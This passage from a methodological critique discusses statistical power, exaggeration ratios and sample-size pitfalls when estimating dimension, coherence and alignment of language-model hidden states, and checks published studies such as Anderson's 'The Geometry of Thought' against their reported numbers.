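Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose a researcher runs the worked case with only 20 prompts and five chains per model. The standard error is √(56/20), or 1.67°, so an estimate is significant only if its size exceeds 3.3°. Because the true difference is 2°, every significant estimate either overstates it or has the wrong sign. Under the normal approximation, power is about 22% and significant estimates average 4.2° in size, about twice the true difference.

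Gelman and Carlin call this average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power, but becomes a problem below 50%. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on birth ratios suggests a true difference well under 1 point. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from this survey would overstate it by a factor of 25 on average and have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

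Card and colleagues found low power in the language-model research of the time. On SST-2, a test of 1,821 sentences, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.02 percentage points for a study to have 80% power. Papers that claimed improvements reported an average gain of 0.57 points. Card and colleagues predicted adequate power for only 46% of the published comparisons they examined.

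Researchers disagree about whether these error rates are useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they don't help researchers design or interpret studies properly. It recommends reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant (3.3° in the example), and testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. Gelman himself sees the calculations as mainly rhetorical, according to *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025). The critical effect size is easier to compute, and if it is larger than any plausible true effect, it also shows that any significant estimate would be exaggerated.

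### Fixing the plan

The written plan should specify *K*, *M*, the source of the prompts, the layer and token positions, the estimator with all its settings, and the result that would count as support for the claim. *M* should be fixed even when generating chains takes little compute, because a nearest-neighbour dimension estimate can change with the number of chains per prompt. The plan should also include a rule for chains that end early or repeat themselves, since excluding them after seeing the results can create a difference between models.

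Fixing *K* in advance matters most when a result is close to the threshold. A researcher who gets a p-value of 0.06 may want to add 20 prompts and test again, but List and colleagues warn that this raises the false positive rate. If new prompts are expensive, the researcher can instead plan interim tests after set numbers of prompts, each with a stricter threshold. Pilot prompts should stay out of the final sample if the researcher used their results to choose the layer or the direction of the effect.

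## Checking published claims against their number of prompts

A reader can check many published claims about dimension or curvature without seeing the data, because a methods section often gives enough numbers to work out what the estimate could have been. The check consists of five questions:

1. Which states entered the estimate?
2. How many prompts did they come from?
3. What is the largest value that the design and the software could have returned?
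4. What value would the same procedure give without the claimed structure?
5. How wide is the interval, and what did the researchers resample to get it?

Claims in the same paper can rest on different samples, so each claim needs its own answers.

### 25,000 trajectories, one state from each

Samuel Anderson's *The Geometry of Thought* compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on law, science, mathematics and programming. It reports that d95 for legal reasoning falls from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, and calls this "crystallization". In science and mathematics, d95 hardly changes.

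The analysis covers more than 25,000 chains from about 13,000 prompts that each model answered once at temperature 0. This design is a strength of the study because no prompt counts more than once for either model.

But the d95 values use only one state per chain, recorded at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. They therefore describe how the prompts differ once the model has read them, and give little information about the reasoning that follows. Anderson computes the clustering scores from the same states, so the "strategic modes" reported for code are clusters of 164 programming problems before any solution has begun.

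With one state per prompt, the number of directions can't exceed the number of prompts minus one, or the length of the state vector if that is smaller (4,096 entries for the 8B model and 8,192 for the 70B model).

| Domain | Prompts | Directions available (8B, 70B) | d95, 8B | d95, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 164 | 163, 163 | 115 | 92 |
| Science | 500 | 499, 499 | 237 | 235 |
| Law | 5,000 | 4,096, 4,999 | 501 | 274 |
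| Mathematics | 7,473 | 4,096, 7,472 | 501 | 501 |

Anderson describes code as the most compact domain, but code also has the fewest prompts. Its d95 is 56% to 71% of the available directions, compared with about 47% for science.

If the true participation ratio were 300 in every domain, the bias formula shows that differences in the number of prompts alone would give expected estimates of about 106 for code, 188 for science, 283 for law and 288 for mathematics. d95 tends to be biased in the same direction. The domains may well differ, but we can't establish that from these values.

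Anderson lists dataset size among the study's limitations and accepts that differences between domains may partly reflect the data. Further analysis of the stored states could test this. The legal prompts could be divided into 30 separate samples of 164, the mathematics prompts into 45 and the science prompts into three. If d95 for these samples were still well above the values for code, that would support the ranking.

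The comparison between the two models is much less exposed to this problem, because both answered the same number of prompts in each domain.

### The same dimension in three conditions

A d95 of exactly 501 appears three times in the table, across two subjects and two models whose vectors differ in length. This would be unlikely if the software could return any value.

Anderson also reports the ratio of this global d95 to a local d95, which is the median of the values computed within single chains. The ratio is 9.82 in the three conditions with a d95 of 501, and 4.65 for science in the 8B model. Dividing gives the local values:

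- 501/9.82 = 51.0
- 237/4.65 = 51.0.

So the local dimension is apparently 51 in four of the eight conditions.

Limits of 500 and 50 on the number of components would produce the d95 values of 501 and 51. A common way to compute d95 is to count the components at which the running total of variance is still below 95%, then add one. If the software extracts only 500 components and they hold less than 95% of the variance, this method counts all 500 and returns 501. In the same way, a limit of 50 gives 51.

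This explanation is an inference from the repeated values, and Anderson reports no such limit. If the explanation is correct, the limit of 50 applied in only some conditions, because the other four ratios imply local dimensions of about 84 to 280.

If the limits existed, the value of 501 for mathematics would only mean "more than 500" in both models. The true values could then be 600 and 1,500, so the reported invariance would have no support. For law, the drop to 274 would still be real, but it would be larger than the reported 45%.

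The claim that legal reasoning becomes "untangled" would be more doubtful. It rests on the global-to-local ratio falling from 9.82 to 0.98, a factor of ten. The global dimension fell by a factor of only 1.8, while the implied local dimension rose from 51 to about 280, a factor of 5.5. If 51 is a software limit, most of the fall in the ratio could come from a change in settings. The discussion section adds to the doubt by giving a ratio of about 1.1 for the 8B model, although that figure may refer to a pilot on a different legal dataset.

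A ratio of 1 wouldn't show that a surface is flat, and a flat surface can have a ratio above 1. For example, if all states lay in a flat subspace of 300 dimensions and each answer varied along only 50 of them, the ratio would be about 6.

Recomputing d95 with every component would settle the question. Anderson submitted *The Geometry of Thought* in January 2026 and planned to release the code on acceptance, sharing it with qualified researchers on request until then.

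### Intervals for alignment but not for dimension

Anderson gives bootstrap intervals for *alignment* but no interval for any d95. Alignment measures how closely the direction from a chain's first state to its last matches the average direction over all chains. For law, alignment rose from 0.72 to 0.94, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.30 for the increase.

That interval is surprisingly wide for 5,000 prompts. Alignment lies between −1 and 1, so with a mean of 0.72 its standard deviation can't exceed √(1 − 0.72²), or 0.69. The larger model's standard deviation was 0.027. The standard error of the difference should therefore be at most about (0.69 + 0.027)/√5,000 = 0.010, which gives an interval of at most about ±0.02 instead of ±0.08. Anderson doesn't state what the bootstrap resampled, and it may have been a much smaller subsample.

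The legal result is clear even if its interval is too wide. The width matters more for mathematics, where Anderson takes an interval from −0.07 to 0.05 as confirmation that alignment doesn't change with scale. That interval rules out an increase as large as the 0.15 found in science, but a claim of no change requires a margin chosen in advance.

Alignment may also depend on how answers end. Anderson stopped every answer at 512 tokens, and an answer cut off mid-sentence probably ends in a different kind of state from a finished one. If the larger model finished more of its legal answers, that alone could raise alignment. Repeating the comparison on only the prompts for which both models finished their answers would test this.

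### A coherence of −0.4

Anderson's *coherence*, the average cosine between successive steps of a chain, lies between −0.42 and −0.40 in all eight conditions. Anderson interprets these negative values as a zig-zag built into the transformer architecture, and suggests that attention and feedforward layers push the state in opposing directions.

The paper gives 0 as the value for a random walk and −1 for a complete reversal at every step, but omits the value for unrelated states, which is −0.5. Under the noise baseline for a stationary series, a correlation of 0.16 to 0.20 between neighbouring states is enough to produce the reported coherence without any reversal.

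The near-identical values are also less remarkable than they look. Any correlation between neighbouring states from 0 to 0.2 gives a coherence between −0.5 and −0.4, so domains could differ noticeably in this correlation and still have almost the same coherence. Weak correlation is plausible in the final layer, where the state is used to predict a different token at each position.

The proposed mechanism doesn't match the measurement very well either. Attention and feedforward layers alternate as one token passes through the network, but coherence compares different tokens at the same layer. Recomputing the cosine at wider token spacings would help distinguish a stationary series from a noisy path with a steady direction.

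### What the legal result can support

The study's best-supported finding is that the 70B model's states spread over fewer linear directions than the 8B model's after reading the same kind of legal prompts. Both values are far below the number of directions available, and 5,000 prompts is a large sample. The study doesn't report an uncertainty interval, but one could be estimated by recomputing the values on half-samples of the prompts.

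Attributing the drop to scale is harder because the study has one model at each size, and the two come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Anderson acknowledges that two sizes from one model family can't establish a general pattern and proposes testing intermediate sizes and other families. Testing several sizes from the same release would also separate the effect of size from that of the release.

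Anderson also argues that this geometry determines whether a reasoning endpoint is predictable. A small network predicted the final state of a legal reasoning chain from its first two states, and a decoder then identified the answer in 63.6% of held-out cases, 10 points above the baselines. This result is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 1.8 points when 15% of 5,000 prompts are held out. However, the chains came from the 8B model, whose legal reasoning Anderson does not classify as crystalline. Testing whether crystallization makes answers more predictable would require repeating the experiment in several conditions, including legal reasoning in the 70B model.

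### Fifty questions and twenty neighbours

In *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (retitled *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* in the revised version), Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's middle layers combine information into abstract features while its outer layers mostly pass information on. Part of their evidence is that the local dimension is lower in the middle layers.

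For that estimate, they took 50 GSM8K questions and generated at most 30 tokens for each, always choosing the most probable next token. This gives up to 1,500 states per layer from 50 chains. They pooled the states and applied the Levina–Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours, averaging the log ratios before inverting.

Each state in a full-length chain shares its answer with 29 others, so all 20 of its nearest neighbours could come from that answer. If distance didn't depend on which answer a state came from, only about 2% of neighbours (29 out of 1,499) would come from the same answer. The actual share could be much higher, and it may change from layer to layer. In an early layer, a comma's nearest neighbours may be commas in other answers, while in a deeper layer, with more context mixed in, they may be other words in the same answer.

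That change could lower the estimate by itself. With 20 neighbours, a random walk gives an estimated dimension of about 2.4 for a token in the middle of a chain. Suppose the estimate is 12 when the neighbours come from other answers. If half the states instead had neighbours from their own answer, the estimate would fall to 1/(0.5/2.4 + 0.5/12) = 4, even though the 50 answers as a whole would be no more compact.

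The layer comparison used the same tokens at every layer, so differences in the text can't explain the dip. Zhang and colleagues also found lower dimensions in the interior layers of other Qwen models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B, though Gemma showed less of a single sharp minimum. It is still unclear whether the dip describes different questions, different tokens or the path of one answer. Thirty tokens may also cover only the opening of an answer. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 in another analysis.

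The first thing to add is a count, for each layer, of how many neighbours come from the same answer. The estimate could then be repeated with neighbours from other questions only. A new sample of 1,500 questions, using only the state at token 15 from each, would be better still. The number of states would stay the same, but no two would share a question. This would take 22,500 generated tokens instead of 1,500, and GSM8K has more than enough questions.

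The dimension estimate also needs an interval. Leaving out one question at a time and recomputing the difference between the middle and outer layers would show whether a few questions produce the dip.

The broader argument rests on more than dimension. In one test, the researchers built word sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share a pattern. They trained a classifier to recognise six patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on another that shared no words, so memorising words couldn't help. The patterns were easier to recover from the middle layers. Each vocabulary had 120 sequences, but the sample size for a claim about abstract rules in general is six, because the test used only six patterns.

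The researchers also ranked attention heads by how much they seemed to combine information, then disabled them in order. Disabling the top-ranked heads first damaged performance much more than disabling the bottom-ranked or randomly chosen ones. The ranking came from only ten GSM8K questions, but random errors in it would normally shrink the difference between the groups. The small sample is therefore not a strong objection to this result, provided the performance test used other questions. More questions would matter more for identifying exactly which layers contain the combining heads.

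### Low dimension within one answer

Ma and colleagues estimate dimension within single answers, so each point's neighbours all come from the same answer. Their prompts come from the "Other" section of MMLU. Each model wrote one answer per prompt, of up to 15,000 tokens, at a temperature of 0.7. They compare models using the final layer.

Resampling prompts was the right choice for the paper's intervals, but it doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't judge how reliable the intervals are.

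This design suits the claim that a single answer follows a path of low local dimension. It can't establish that different answers share a low-dimensional surface, because two answers could each follow a simple path in unrelated parts of the space. The conclusion that reasoning is confined to "compact manifolds" needs evidence about where the paths of different answers lie relative to one another.

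Even for a single answer, a dimension below ten is hard to interpret without a null value. The random walk's 2.4 applies to the Levina–Bickel estimator, but the methods section describes the tight local estimator (TLE), also with 20 neighbours, and one figure caption calls it a two-nearest-neighbour estimator. Running TLE on artificial chains with the same lengths and autocorrelation, but with steps in many directions, would show how much of the low dimension comes from slow drift.

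A Theiler window would be another useful check. For an answer of 15,000 tokens, excluding pairs of states less than 100 tokens apart would remove only 1.3% of the pairs. To test for a shared surface, the researchers could take one state from each of many answers and search for neighbours among them.

The paper instead compares the answers with the model's vocabulary, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the model processes any context. The local dimension of these vectors is close to the number of entries in each vector. Ma and colleagues conclude that the low dimension of answers comes from inference and not from a limit on what the model can represent. But the difference could come partly from comparing a set of separate vectors with the successive states of an answer.

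### Controls that cannot fail

One control in the same study can't test what it is meant to test. Ma and colleagues shuffled the order of the tokens in each chain and recomputed the dimension and the *information volume*, a measure of how widely the states spread. Neither formula uses the order, so reordering stored states must give exactly the original values.

According to the paper, the controls did not reproduce the compact structure. Shuffling could have that result if the researchers shuffled the text and ran it through the model again, but the methods section describes shuffling within the recorded trajectory. The paper's statement also covers a control in which they shortened the chains to check that long answers weren't responsible. Taken literally, it would mean that the compact structure disappeared in shorter chains, which would count against the claim. It is more likely that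 the wording is loose, and separate results for each control would show what happened.

In another experiment, the researchers added question types one at a time, up to 13, and the dimension grew. If they estimated each answer separately and averaged the results, adding types would raise the average only if the new types had higher dimensions. For example, two types with averages of 6 and 8 give 7 when combined in equal numbers. Pooling states from different prompts could produce growth, but then neighbours could come from other prompts, and the estimate would no longer describe a single answer. The paper doesn't make clear which method this experiment used. Reporting the method and adding the types in several random orders would make the growth curve interpretable.

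### A score that may follow model size

Ma and colleagues also combine their measurements into a score for "reasoning health", which has a rank correlation above 0.9 with model performance on every benchmark they examined. The score is the information volume times the logarithm of the vocabulary's dimension, divided by exp(0.1*d*), where *d* is the answer's dimension.

The unit of observation for this claim is the model, and the researchers correctly resampled models to get the intervals. But the models come from only four families, one of which, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, consists of Qwen models with further training. Models within a family share much of their design and training, so there are fewer independent observations than models.

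The score may also rise with size for a simple reason. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a chain's covariance matrix and *d* is the length of the state vector, the information volume is

½ Σ ln(1 + *d*λᵢ).

Suppose one model's vectors have twice as many entries as another's, with the same variance per entry and the same number of main directions. Both *d* and the eigenvalues double, so each large term in the sum rises by ½ ln 4, or 0.69. With 100 such directions, the information volume is 69 higher even though the path has the same shape. Larger models usually have more entries per vector and better benchmark results, so some of the correlation could come from size alone.

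The number of parameters is therefore the natural null predictor. If it ranks the models almost as well as the score does, the benchmark correlations are weak evidence for the proposed geometry. Comparing models of similar size would be more convincing, as would using a score that does not change when the vectors get longer.
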